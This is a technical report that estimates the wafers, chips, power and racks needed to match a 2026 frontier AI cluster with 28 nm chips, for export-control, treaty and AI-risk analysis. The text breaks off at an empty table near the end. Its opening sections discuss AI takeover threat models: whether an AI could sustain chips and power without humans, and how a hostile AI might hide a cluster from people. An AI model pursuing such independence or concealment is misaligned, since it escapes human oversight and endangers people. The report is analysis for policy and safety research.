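# Matching a frontier AI cluster with 28 nm chips: wafers, hardware, power and visibility

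## What a frontier AI cluster is, and why its old-chip equivalent matters

A frontier AI cluster is one of the world's largest collections of specialised chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. It fills a building or a campus, and the biggest in late 2026 have about as much electrical capacity as a large city uses. The chips are made on the newest manufacturing processes, nearly all of them by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Many more factories can use older processes, such as 28 nanometres (28 nm), which make chips for cars, aircraft and medical devices. Enough of these older chips could in principle do as much arithmetic as a frontier cluster. People who study AI takeover, AI treaties and export controls have practical reasons to ask how many chips that would take, how much electricity they would use, and whether anyone could keep such a cluster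 running or hide it.

### From wafer to rack

Chip manufacture begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the process in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A fabrication plant, or fab, deposits a layer of material on the wafer, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light through a stencil-like photomask, etches away the areas the pattern leaves open, and repeats the cycle through hundreds of steps. The machines treat the whole wafer at once, so trillions of transistors form together. Another facility then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, tests them and packages the ones that work, whose share of the total is called the yield. The number of wafers needed for a cluster therefore depends on the number of chips, the die size and the yield.

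An AI accelerator is a packaged processor, today usually with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, mounted on a board that supplies power and connections. Several accelerators go into a server, and servers go into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. Some accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), have circuits for neural-network operations and little else, while Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) handle a wider range of parallel arithmetic. Specialisation matters more on an older manufacturing process, because the transistors are bigger and fewer fit on a chip.

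A process node is the label for a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits, but it no longer matches any measurable length on the chip. Definitions of "mature" or "legacy" nodes vary slightly, and Campanella and Haigh (2025) draw the line above 28 nm. In this report, mature nodes are 28 nm and older, and intermediate nodes are 7 to 16 nm.

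The newest nodes depend on very few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names TSMC, the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. A 28 nm process doesn't need EUV, which removes one chokepoint, but an accelerator built on it still needs a supply of memory.

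Training and inference load this hardware differently. In training, the chips run the model on large amounts of data and, after each batch, adjust its billions of parameters to reduce its errors. All the chips in a training run work on the same model, so they must constantly exchange results, and one slow link or failed machine can hold up the rest. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit arithmetic, but they do a growing share of the work in 8-bit.

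Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. One copy of a model may need only a handful of modern accelerators, and separate copies exchange little data, so a slow network between them does less harm than in training. Inference can also use lower-precision numbers, often 8 or 4 bits. It needs fast memory, because the chips must read a language model's parameters again for each fragment of text it produces. The same cluster of old chips could therefore be tolerable for inference but bad for training.

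### The reference cluster

The rest of this report uses Colossus 2, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, as its reference cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, estimates that it has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the most of any site in its data for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists its IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing equipment alone, as about 946 MW. New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has more power but less compute, because some chips do more work per watt than others.

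| Site | IT power, November 2026 | Compute, projected for 2026 | IT power per H100e (first figure divided by second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million H100e | about 1,260 W |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.1 million H100e | about 860 W |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1.0 million H100e | about 820 W |

All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI reports that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which implies a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. It gives a factor of 1.3 for the compute of record-holding sites, which implies about 0.85 to 1.4 million H100e. The central figure of 1.1 million is a projection dated 1 July 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had earlier projected 1.4 million for the same site. The Colossus 2 entry is better supported than most because SpaceXAI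 has disclosed chip types and counts.

A data center also needs power for cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Unless it has evidence about the site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At 1.4, Colossus 2 would need a total of about 1,320 MW (946 × 1.4), while San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $42 billion for 946 MW.

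One H100e is the peak throughput of a single Nvidia H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and TSMC makes on a 5 nm-class process. That is 1,979 trillion (about 2×10^15) 8-bit operations per second, or half that in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1.1 million H100e, the reference cluster has a peak of about 2.2×10^21 8-bit operations per second, or 1.1×10^21 in 16-bit. These two totals are calculated from Epoch AI's inputs and are not figures it publishes. A real workload achieves only a share of the peak, called the utilization, which can differ greatly between a modern cluster and an improvised one.

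Comparisons with older hardware depend on the number format. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. This holds only for chips with circuits for the shorter format, which many older chips lack. Suppose an old chip performs 10 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Replacing one H100 would take about 100 such chips for 16-bit work and about 200 for 8-bit work, because the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit.

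The reverse problem arises with an old chip that handles only 8-bit integers. It may compare well with the H100's 8-bit figure, but it has no 16-bit figure to compare for training. Even the 8-bit comparison is loose, because Epoch AI counts floating-point operations, in which each number has an exponent that lets it cover a wide range of sizes. Integers have no exponent, which is usually acceptable for inference but a much bigger problem in training. The H100e measure also excludes newer chips' 4-bit modes, so 1.1 million H100e probably understates Colossus 2's inference capacity.

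The compute needed to match the largest site has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when SpaceXAI launched Colossus 1, by Epoch AI's estimate. The leading site then had about 80,000 to 100,000 H100e, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had reached 760,000. The trend is based on only ten observations. The central estimate is growth of 3.3 times a year, but when Epoch AI randomly varied the data within their margins of error, most results lay between 2.3 and 5.1 times.

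Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then expects a jump to around 3.5 million H100e or more by the start of 2028. If the leading site's compute kept growing at the long-run rate of 3.3 times a year, someone who spent three years building an old-chip match for Colossus 2 would finish with about one thirty-sixth of the leading site's compute (3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 36). Matching a fixed 2026 target is therefore easier than keeping up with the frontier. It may still be enough for some purposes, since a 2026 cluster can do the same work even after someone builds a bigger one.

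The target of 1.1 million H100e is the amount of hardware in a data center, not the size of any particular model's training run. An owner may split a site among many jobs or link several sites for one job.

### Who needs the estimate

The takeover argument starts from the fact that an AI that killed or disabled humanity would still need chips and electricity, which people supply. AI Impacts, a research group, argued that killing everyone would therefore amount to suicide. It estimated that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, and noted that each step of the supply chain has only a few key firms, whose know-how engineers pass to one another and often never write down. AI Impacts granted that an AI could practise chip-making beforehand, but argued that people would notice a semiconductor industry under AI control more easily than a deceptive intention.

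Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, raised a similar doubt in 2025. According to The Sociable's summary, their report lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. RAND's Michael Vermeer made the sceptical case for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, so a slow route to independence would be enough.

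Forecasters disagree about how slowly AI would become self-sufficient. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as AI systems plus the chips, power plants, robots and industry that would let them keep copying themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

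Cotra and Lee argue partly about chip fabs in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that either companies will have trained AI systems on the industry's unwritten knowledge, because doing so is profitable, or the systems will be capable enough to relearn it by trial and error. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts this.

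Both mainly have the advanced supply chain in mind. Some participants in online debates about AI risk question whether an AI would need it at all. They point out that manufacturers arranged that chain for low cost at large scale, not for simplicity. An AI that cared only about survival could accept slow and wasteful methods, such as drawing circuits with electron beams instead of EUV light. Using existing older fabs is a less exotic version of the same fallback. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a stage in which AIs direct human workers, followed by one in which robot factories take over. Old chips might be needed only until that second stage.

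The fallback would need more electricity for the same work, though, because older chips are less efficient, and the grid was the first thing on AI Impacts' list of what fails without people. Whether the fallback would help an AI overall depends on the size of these effects. Such estimates are scarce according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which says that people argue at length about how capable AIs will become but rarely work out how hard a specific technology would be for them to build.

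The same numbers also matter to treaty designers. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), David Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories (fabs) that make them, as an alternative to racing ahead with AI or trusting others not to. In the earlier *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argued that global regulation of the few cutting-edge fabs could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole brain on a computer. Either plan would presumably leave mature-node fabs standing, because modern economies need their output. If those fabs could supply a secret frontier cluster, a treaty would have to monitor them too, which would be a considerable burden on ordinary industry. Otherwise, inspectors could concentrate on far fewer plants.

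The question already matters for export controls. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also restrict sales of the equipment for making them. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese manufacturers, cut off from the newest tools, were turning to the less advanced chips they could still produce. Campanella and Haigh fault US policy for neglecting older chips, but they are concerned with supply for cars, aircraft and other goods. Whether older chips are also a loophole for AI depends on how many of them it takes to replace a new one.

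How much the old-chip equivalent matters also depends on the buyer's other options. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, more than half the reference cluster. A government that can get advanced chips that way has little reason to build a cluster from 28 nm chips. The old-chip route matters most where smuggling and legal purchase have both failed, or where the advanced fabs no longer exist.

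### Building it, running it, hiding it

Whether anyone could build the equivalent depends on how many wafers, chips, racks and megawatts it would take, and how much throughput would remain after losses from memory, networks and breakdowns. These quantities are mostly enough for an export-control official, since a rival state has workers, power stations and trade to keep its machines running.

Keeping the cluster running takes a continuous supply of electricity and replacement chips. A country might fill a hall with old chips from a stockpile but lack the fab capacity to replace the ones that fail. An AI without human help would face far heavier demands, because it would have to run the power stations, the fabs and the suppliers of both.

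Visibility matters most to a treaty inspector, and making a cluster feasible can also make it easier to detect. A design that makes up for poor chips by using more of them needs more buildings, more cooling and a bigger grid connection, all of which are hard to conceal. A hostile AI would need to conceal them only while people could still look for the cluster and act against it.

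## An estimate from the specifications of real 28 nm chips

Two 28 nm chips from the mid-2010s allow a rough estimate of how much old hardware would match Colossus 2. Google's first TPU does little besides 8-bit integer inference, while Nvidia's K80 is a general-purpose graphics processor. Google ran both in its data centers, and its engineers published a comparison of their speed and power. At peak throughput, matching the reference cluster would take about 24 million TPUs, which would need 5.2 GW with their servers, or about 390 million K80 dies, which would need 58 GW even without servers. These totals, and all others below without a named source, are this report's own calculations from the inputs shown.

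### From throughput to wafers and watts

The calculation starts with the number of chips:

chips = target throughput ÷ throughput per chip

The target is the reference cluster's 1.1 million H100e. The simplest method is to work out how many 28 nm chips replace one H100 and multiply by 1.1 million, even though the cluster itself uses newer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), these are Nvidia's B200 and B300.

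The H100e measure uses the H100's ordinary, "dense" rate of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's datasheet lists twice that rate, 3,958 trillion, which is easy to use by mistake. The datasheet marks the higher figure with an asterisk because it applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which half of the model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern and the chip can skip them. Lockwood's technical notes on the H100 give the same dense rate for 8-bit integers as for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so an old integer chip's rate can be compared directly with the dense rate.

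The next step is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer:

gross dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the area of one die. The left-hand term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The right-hand term divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, to subtract the incomplete dies around the rim.

Some of those dies will have a fatal defect. If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is:

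yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The area is in square centimetres, and the defect density is the average number of defects per square centimetre. This is the Poisson model. *CarbonClarity* (2025), a study of emissions from chip manufacture, applies it to TSMC's 5, 7 and 10 nm processes.

The estimates here use 0.1 defects per cm². *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* (Cutress, 2020) reported that anything below 0.5 is usually good and that TSMC's 7 nm process had reached 0.09. *Photonics for Sustainable Computing* (2024) also assumes 0.1 when it compares optical and electronic chips. Neither figure was measured on a 28 nm line. An experienced manufacturer should be able to achieve 0.1 on a process it has run for more than a decade, but someone restarting an abandoned fab might do much worse.

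*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) reports that standard yield models give a yield of around 60% for a 510 mm² die at a defect density of 0.09. The Poisson formula gives a similar figure, 63%.

Defects often cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would. *ECO-CHIP* (2023), another carbon-footprint model, therefore uses a negative binomial formula, yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. The choice of formula hardly matters unless the process has many defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield of a TPU-sized die is 73% with α = 3, compared with 72% under random scatter.

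The remaining steps are simple:

wafers = chips ÷ (gross dies per wafer × yield)

IT power = chips × power per chip, including its share of the server

facility power = IT power × PUE

racks = IT power ÷ power per rack

The baseline uses a PUE of 1.4, which Epoch AI assumes for sites outside the largest cloud companies. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey of operators, found an average of 1.52 across all sites and 1.45 across the respondents' largest ones. New buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the climate helps with cooling. These are annual averages, while Epoch AI's figure is for peak demand, which determines the size of the grid connection the site needs.

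In the same survey, operators' typical racks averaged just over 11 kW in 2026, or 7.8 kW without a few very dense sites, though the most common answer was still 4 to 5 kW. This estimate uses 11 kW per rack as its baseline. Older chips don't need exotic cooling at that density, so an ordinary machine hall would do.

### The integer case

Google began designing the TPU after a 2013 projection that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centers needed, and had the chip running 15 months after the project started. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. The TPU is built around a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total. The chip loads a block of the model's weights into the grid and then passes the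 input data across it, so each number it fetches is used in many multiplications.

The grid has 65,536 units, each of which does two operations per cycle (a multiplication and an addition). At 700 million cycles per second, its peak throughput is 92 trillion operations per second. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so matching one takes 1,979 ÷ 92 = 21.5 TPUs, and matching the reference cluster takes about 24 million.

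Google never gave the exact die size. The published version of the paper by Jouppi and colleagues says only that the die is less than half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor, so 331 mm² is an upper limit. At that size, 177 dies fit on a wafer (213.6 − 36.6). At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is e^(−0.331), or 72%, which leaves 127 working chips per wafer. The cluster would need about 190,000 wafers (23.7 million ÷ 127). If the die were 300 mm², it would need about 160,000.

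The wafers would be cheap compared with an AI data center. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips assembled from several dies, assumes that finished silicon costs $0.034 per mm² on a 40 nm process and $0.056 on a 12 nm one. If the price at 28 nm lies between the two, 190,000 wafers would cost roughly $450 million to $740 million. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. The silicon price excludes packaging, memory, servers and buildings, which would account for nearly all of the cost of a 28 nm cluster.

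Electricity is a bigger obstacle. Each TPU has a thermal design power of 75 W, the most that its power supply and cooling have to handle. Google put four in a server with a design power of 861 W, or 215 W per TPU. Rounding this up to 220 W allows a little for network switches. Each H100e would then need 4.7 kW (21.5 × 220 W), compared with about 860 W at Colossus 2. The whole cluster would need 5.2 GW, 5.5 times the IT power of Colossus 2. With a PUE of 1.4, the facility would need 7.3 GW, about nine times the average draw of San Diego.

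At 11 kW per rack, the cluster would fill about 470,000 racks with about 50 TPUs each. Some AI facilities now have racks that draw more than 100 kW. If all the racks in Colossus 2 drew 100 kW, it would have fewer than 10,000.

The four TPUs account for about a third of their server's power budget. Most of the rest goes to the host, an ordinary server with two Intel processors that sends the TPUs their instructions and data. Six million servers would need 12 million of those processors. Each has a 662 mm² die, twice the maximum size of the TPU's die. At the same defect density, the processors would take about 280,000 wafers, more than the TPUs. Intel made them on a 22 nm process, which is newer than the mature nodes considered here.

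A purpose-built cluster could presumably attach more TPUs to each host, but only up to a limit, because running TPUs also loads the host. When Jouppi and colleagues ran four TPUs at full load on one of Google's neural networks, the host drew 69% of its own full power. The figure of 190,000 wafers is best read as covering only the accelerators, and the total could be two or three times as large.

The 5.2 GW is also a capacity, and the cluster would normally draw less. Google measured a busy TPU server drawing 384 W, less than half its design power. At that rate the cluster would draw about 2.3 GW. Colossus 2's 946 MW is a capacity too, so 5.2 GW is the right figure to compare with it, but an operator who could tolerate an occasional slowdown might build for less. Reducing the workload would save little power, because the TPU's designers had no time to add many energy-saving features. An idle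 server still drew 290 W, or 1.7 GW for the whole cluster.

All of this assumes that every TPU runs at its peak rate, which its slow memory prevented in most of Google's own applications.

### The graphics-chip case

Each K80 card has two 28 nm dies of 561 mm². A die has 2,496 multiply-and-add units for 32-bit floating-point numbers. At 560 million cycles per second, these units perform 2.8 trillion operations per second. AI researchers often used K80s in 2015, including for training, which the TPU can't do.

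The H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second is the natural comparison, because training mostly uses that format. The K80 is no faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. Nvidia's data-center chips got faster 16-bit arithmetic only with the P100, two generations later, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist. Matching one H100 therefore takes 989 ÷ 2.8, or about 350, K80 dies, and matching the reference cluster takes about 390 million.

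About 98 of these dies fit on a wafer, and at a 57% yield 56 of them work, so the cluster would need 7 million wafers. At 150 W per die, it would draw 53 kW per H100e and 58 GW in total. Google's eight-die K80 server had a design power of 1,838 W, or 230 W per die. At that rate, the total would be 89 GW.

| | Integer case (first TPU) | Graphics-chip case (K80) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per die | 92 trillion (8-bit integer) | 2.8 trillion (32-bit floating-point) |
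| H100 rate to match | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 989 trillion (16-bit) |
| Dies per H100e | 21.5 | about 350 |
| Dies for the reference cluster | 24 million | 390 million |
| Working dies per wafer | 127 | 56 |
| Wafers, accelerators only | 190,000 | 7 million |
| Power of the chips alone | 1.8 GW | 58 GW |
| IT power with servers | 5.2 GW | 89 GW |
| Facility power at PUE 1.4 | 7.3 GW | 125 GW |
| Racks at 11 kW | 470,000 | 8.1 million |

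Nvidia advertised a higher speed for the K80, 8.7 trillion operations per second for a two-die card, but that figure depends on Boost mode, which raises the clock rate. Google turned Boost mode off because, with it on, each server would have had to hold fewer cards to keep them cool. At the advertised speed, the cluster would need about 250 million dies and 4.5 million wafers. Its power use would hardly change, because Boost mode made the chip 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times as much power on the one application that Google tested.

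*AI Chips*, a 2020 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that older AI chips bring costs and delays at least ten times those of the newest ones, mainly because of the energy they use. It put the penalty for older or general-purpose chips at tens to thousands of times. A K80 cluster matching Colossus 2 would need 94 times its IT power, which is within that range. A TPU cluster would need 5.5 times, well below CSET's minimum, though CSET measured overall cost, not power, and compared old chips with the best of 2020.

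### Why the two chips differ so much

The TPU and the K80 are from the same manufacturing generation, but the TPU does 33 times as many operations per second on at most 60% of the silicon and with half the power. It has 26 times as many arithmetic units (65,536 against 2,496) and a clock 1.25 times as fast. In the table, the K80 needs only about 16 times as many dies as the TPU, because the TPU has to match the H100's 8-bit rate and the K80 its 16-bit rate, which is half as high.

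Precision explains much of this. An arithmetic unit for short integers is far smaller than one for long floating-point numbers. Dally gives the energy and area of each operation on a 45 nm process, and adding the multiplication to the addition gives the cost of one step of a neural-network calculation:

| One multiplication and one addition | Energy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, 32-bit running total | 0.3 picojoules | about 420 µm² |
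| 16-bit floating-point, 32-bit running total | 2.0 picojoules | about 5,800 µm² |
| 32-bit floating-point throughout | 4.6 picojoules | about 11,900 µm² |

By these figures, the K80's type of arithmetic takes about 15 times the energy and 28 times the area of the TPU's. The ratios would differ slightly at 28 nm but should be of the same order of magnitude.

The other cause is specialisation. A general-purpose processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers before it can calculate. Dally puts the energy for this overhead at about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A chip that performs a block of matrix arithmetic with one instruction incurs this overhead only once per block. With Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instructions, the overhead falls to 16% of the energy used for the arithmetic.

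The TPU takes this further. It has about a dozen instructions, one of which can keep the grid busy for thousands of cycles. Its control circuits take up 2% of the die. Jouppi (2025) says in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the grid reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. The K80 has no matrix instructions, and it devotes silicon and energy to graphics and scientific computing features that a neural network never uses.

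The same two causes explain most of the progress in AI chips since 28 nm. Dally found that 8-bit inference throughput per Nvidia chip grew about 1,000-fold in the ten years from the K20X, a 28 nm relative of the K80, to the H100. Dally attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. An old fab could in principle make a chip with every improvement except the last.

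The TPU gives some support to that last number. It performs 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt of design power (92 ÷ 75), and the H100, at up to 700 W, performs 2.8 trillion. The H100 is only 2.3 times as efficient in 8-bit arithmetic, despite its much newer process. But its 700 W also powers fast memory and fast links to other chips, which the TPU lacks, and adding them to the TPU would widen the gap in efficiency.

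The gap is wider for whole servers. Nvidia's standard eight-GPU server uses 11.3 kW, or 1.4 kW per H100. The TPU servers need 4.7 kW to match the peak performance of one H100, 3.3 times as much. The rest of the 5.5-fold difference from Colossus 2 comes from progress since the H100.

Even the K80 comes much closer to the H100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Without its matrix units, the H100 performs 67 trillion of these operations per second by Lockwood's figures. Matching that would take 24 K80 dies, compared with 350 when the H100 uses its matrix units. A scientific simulation that needs 32-bit precision would therefore be at much less of a disadvantage on old graphics chips than AI training would.

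### Why neither chip can represent a training chip

The integer case is too optimistic for training, which needs finer adjustments than 8-bit integers can usually record. The TPU can handle 16-bit integers, but only at a quarter of its full speed, and they also lack the range of floating-point numbers. The TPU uses the weights in its memory as read-only data, which suits a finished model but not one whose weights change after every batch. Google bought graphics processors for training and kept the TPU for inference.

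An estimate based on the K80 is too low for a chip designed for AI. The K80 can train a model, but it uses 32-bit arithmetic where 16-bit would mostly suffice, and it incurs the full instruction overhead on each step. An engineer designing a 28 nm AI chip in 2026 would keep the TPU's grid but give it 16-bit floating-point units. By Dally's figures, those units take nearly seven times the energy and 14 times the area of the TPU's integer units, but about half the area of the K80's 32-bit units.

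A 28 nm training cluster should therefore fall between the two cases, needing from 190,000 to 7 million wafers and from 5 to 89 GW of power. The specifications of old products can't narrow these ranges, but a design study of a 28 nm training chip can.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the integer case shows which assumptions affect the estimate most. The last row uses a different chip, for comparison.

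| Change from the baseline | Wafers | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.1 defects per cm², 8-bit, PUE 1.4) | 190,000 | 5.2 GW | 7.3 GW |
| 0.05 defects per cm² | 160,000 | 5.2 GW | 7.3 GW |
| 0.5 defects per cm² | 700,000 | 5.2 GW | 7.3 GW |
| 16-bit integers, against the H100's 16-bit rate | 370,000 | 10.4 GW | 14.6 GW |
| PUE of 1.2 | 190,000 | 5.2 GW | 6.2 GW |
| PUE of 1.52 | 190,000 | 5.2 GW | 7.9 GW |
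| Power of the TPUs alone, without servers | 190,000 | 1.8 GW | 2.5 GW |
| K80 in place of the TPU, 16-bit | 7 million | 89 GW | 125 GW |

PUE matters least. Assuming an average data center's cooling instead of a large cloud company's raises the facility's power by about a quarter and doesn't change the number of chips.

Yield affects only the number of wafers needed, but the effect is large when the process is poor. Halving the baseline defect density reduces that number by about 15%, while raising it to 0.5 per cm² nearly quadruples the number. At 1 defect per cm², only one TPU in 27 would work and the cluster would need 3.7 million wafers. The effect is greater for larger dies. For the K80, raising the defect density from 0.1 to 0.5 per cm² increases the number of wafers from 7 million to 66 million.

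A designer who expected a poor process could avoid most of that penalty by making the dies smaller. If the TPU's circuits were split across four 83 mm² dies, 66% of the dies would work at 0.5 defects per cm², and the cluster would need about 180,000 wafers, slightly fewer than the baseline. This estimate ignores the circuits that each die would have to duplicate and the extra packaging. *CATCH*, which accounts for such costs, also found that the best die size depends on the defect density. Poor yield is therefore a much more serious problem for someone copying an old design than for someone free to make a new one.

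Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit integers doubles both the wafers and the power needed, because the TPU slows to a quarter of its 8-bit rate while the H100 slows to half. If Colossus 2 ran a model in its chips' 4-bit mode, at twice the 8-bit speed, matching it would take twice as many TPUs as at 8-bit, since the TPU has no faster mode than 8-bit.

All the totals scale with the target, which is also uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for Colossus 2 is roughly 0.85 to 1.4 million H100e, which corresponds to about 140,000 to 240,000 wafers and 4.0 to 6.6 GW in the integer case. Epoch AI also projects that the site will grow to 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, which would increase every total by about two-thirds.

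Chip design matters more than anything else in the table. Replacing the TPU with the K80 multiplies the number of wafers by 37 and the IT power by 17, even though both are 28 nm chips from the same period. Jouppi and colleagues, who developed the TPU in 15 months, thought that with more time they might have raised its clock rate by 50% on the same process. That would cut the cluster to about 16 million chips and 120,000 wafers.

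## Models of an AI chip designed for an older process

Google's TPU v2 of 2017 is a good starting point for estimating a 28 nm training chip. It kept the first TPU's specialisation but added 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and it was made on a 16 nm process, which is fairly close to 28 nm. In the training-chip case, which moves this design back to 28 nm, matching the reference cluster in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 47 million chips, 1 million wafers and 22 GW. A more modern design might need several times less power, though the main evidence is a simulation. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

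### Moving a design to another process

Engineers once had a simple rule for this. If a new process shrank every dimension of a circuit, and its voltage, by a factor of k, then:

area falls by k²

delay falls by k

energy per operation falls by k³

Energy falls fastest because it is proportional to the circuit's capacitance, which shrinks by k, and to the square of the voltage. This rule, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when lowering the voltage further would have made transistors leak too much current.

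Node labels are no longer a reliable guide to density. If density scaled with the labels, a 16 nm process would fit 3.1 times as many transistors into the same area as a 28 nm one (28² ÷ 16²), but the gain between two Nvidia chips was only about 2 times. The K80's 28 nm die has 7.1 billion transistors on 561 mm², or 12.7 million per mm². Its 16 nm successor, the P100, has 15.3 billion on 610 mm², or 25 million per mm², according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020).

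Stillmaker and Baas (2017), in *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance*, replaced the old rule with curves fitted to circuit simulations, for processes from 180 nm to 7 nm. Each process has its own coefficients, and V is the supply voltage:

energy = a₂V² + a₁V + a₀

delay = b₃V³ + b₂V² + b₁V + b₀

To estimate a design's energy on another process, an engineer calculates the energy on both processes and multiplies the design's known energy by the ratio of the new value to the old. The same method works for delay.

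*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM about AI chips made at 12 nm, uses these equations together with published price estimates. Its factors for newer and slightly older processes, with 12 nm set to 1, are:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
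| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |

A circuit moved from 12 nm to 5 nm therefore takes up 22% of its original area and uses 43% of its original power. Moving it from 5 nm to 3 nm reduces the area further but not the power.

A single factor for a whole chip is only an approximation, because the parts of a chip improve at different rates. Google's engineers compared the energy used by each part at 45 nm and at 7 nm in their "Ten Lessons" paper on three generations of TPU. kevins981 (2021), in *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, summarises the results:

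| Part | Energy at 45 nm ÷ energy at 7 nm |
|---|---|
| Adders | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Multipliers | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Wires, per unit length | less than 2 |
| External memory (DRAM) | 6.3 |

An old process thus falls furthest behind in arithmetic and less far behind in moving data around the chip. The improvement in external memory came from high-bandwidth memory, which is a separate product, so a 28 nm chip could benefit from it too if its builder could get the memory. AMD sold a 28 nm graphics chip with an early version of it in 2015.

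### The training-chip case

Google designed the TPU v2 for efficient training at scale, after a first TPU that only ran inference, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. The chip has two grids of 128 by 128 multiply-and-add units. Google's "Ten Lessons" paper lists a peak of 46 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a die of less than 625 mm² and a design power of 460 W, including the chip's share of its server's power.

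At 28 nm, the density is halved, so a die of the same size has room for one grid instead of two. The clock can stay at the TPU v2's 700 million cycles per second, because the first TPU ran at that speed at 28 nm. Peak throughput would therefore halve to 23 trillion operations per second.

The effect on power is less certain. If each operation took twice as much energy as at 16 nm, a chip doing half as many of them would still draw 460 W. Published estimates lie on both sides of that doubling. Ganti and Xu (2026), in *From LLM to Silicon*, modelled one AI chip at several nodes, and their figures imply that 28 nm takes 1.4 times the energy of 14 nm. CSET's 2020 cost model implies a factor of 3.7 between 28 nm and 16 nm. With a factor of 2, the calculation is:

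989 ÷ 23 = 43 chips per H100e

43 × 1.1 million = 47 million chips

47 million ÷ 46 working chips per wafer = 1 million wafers

47 million × 460 W = 22 GW

The figure of 46 working chips per wafer comes from the same formulas as before, with a 625 mm² die and 0.1 defects per cm². The cluster would use 23 times the IT power of Colossus 2, and at a PUE of 1.4 the whole facility would need 30 GW.

| | Integer case | Training-chip case | Graphics-chip case |
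|---|---|---|---|
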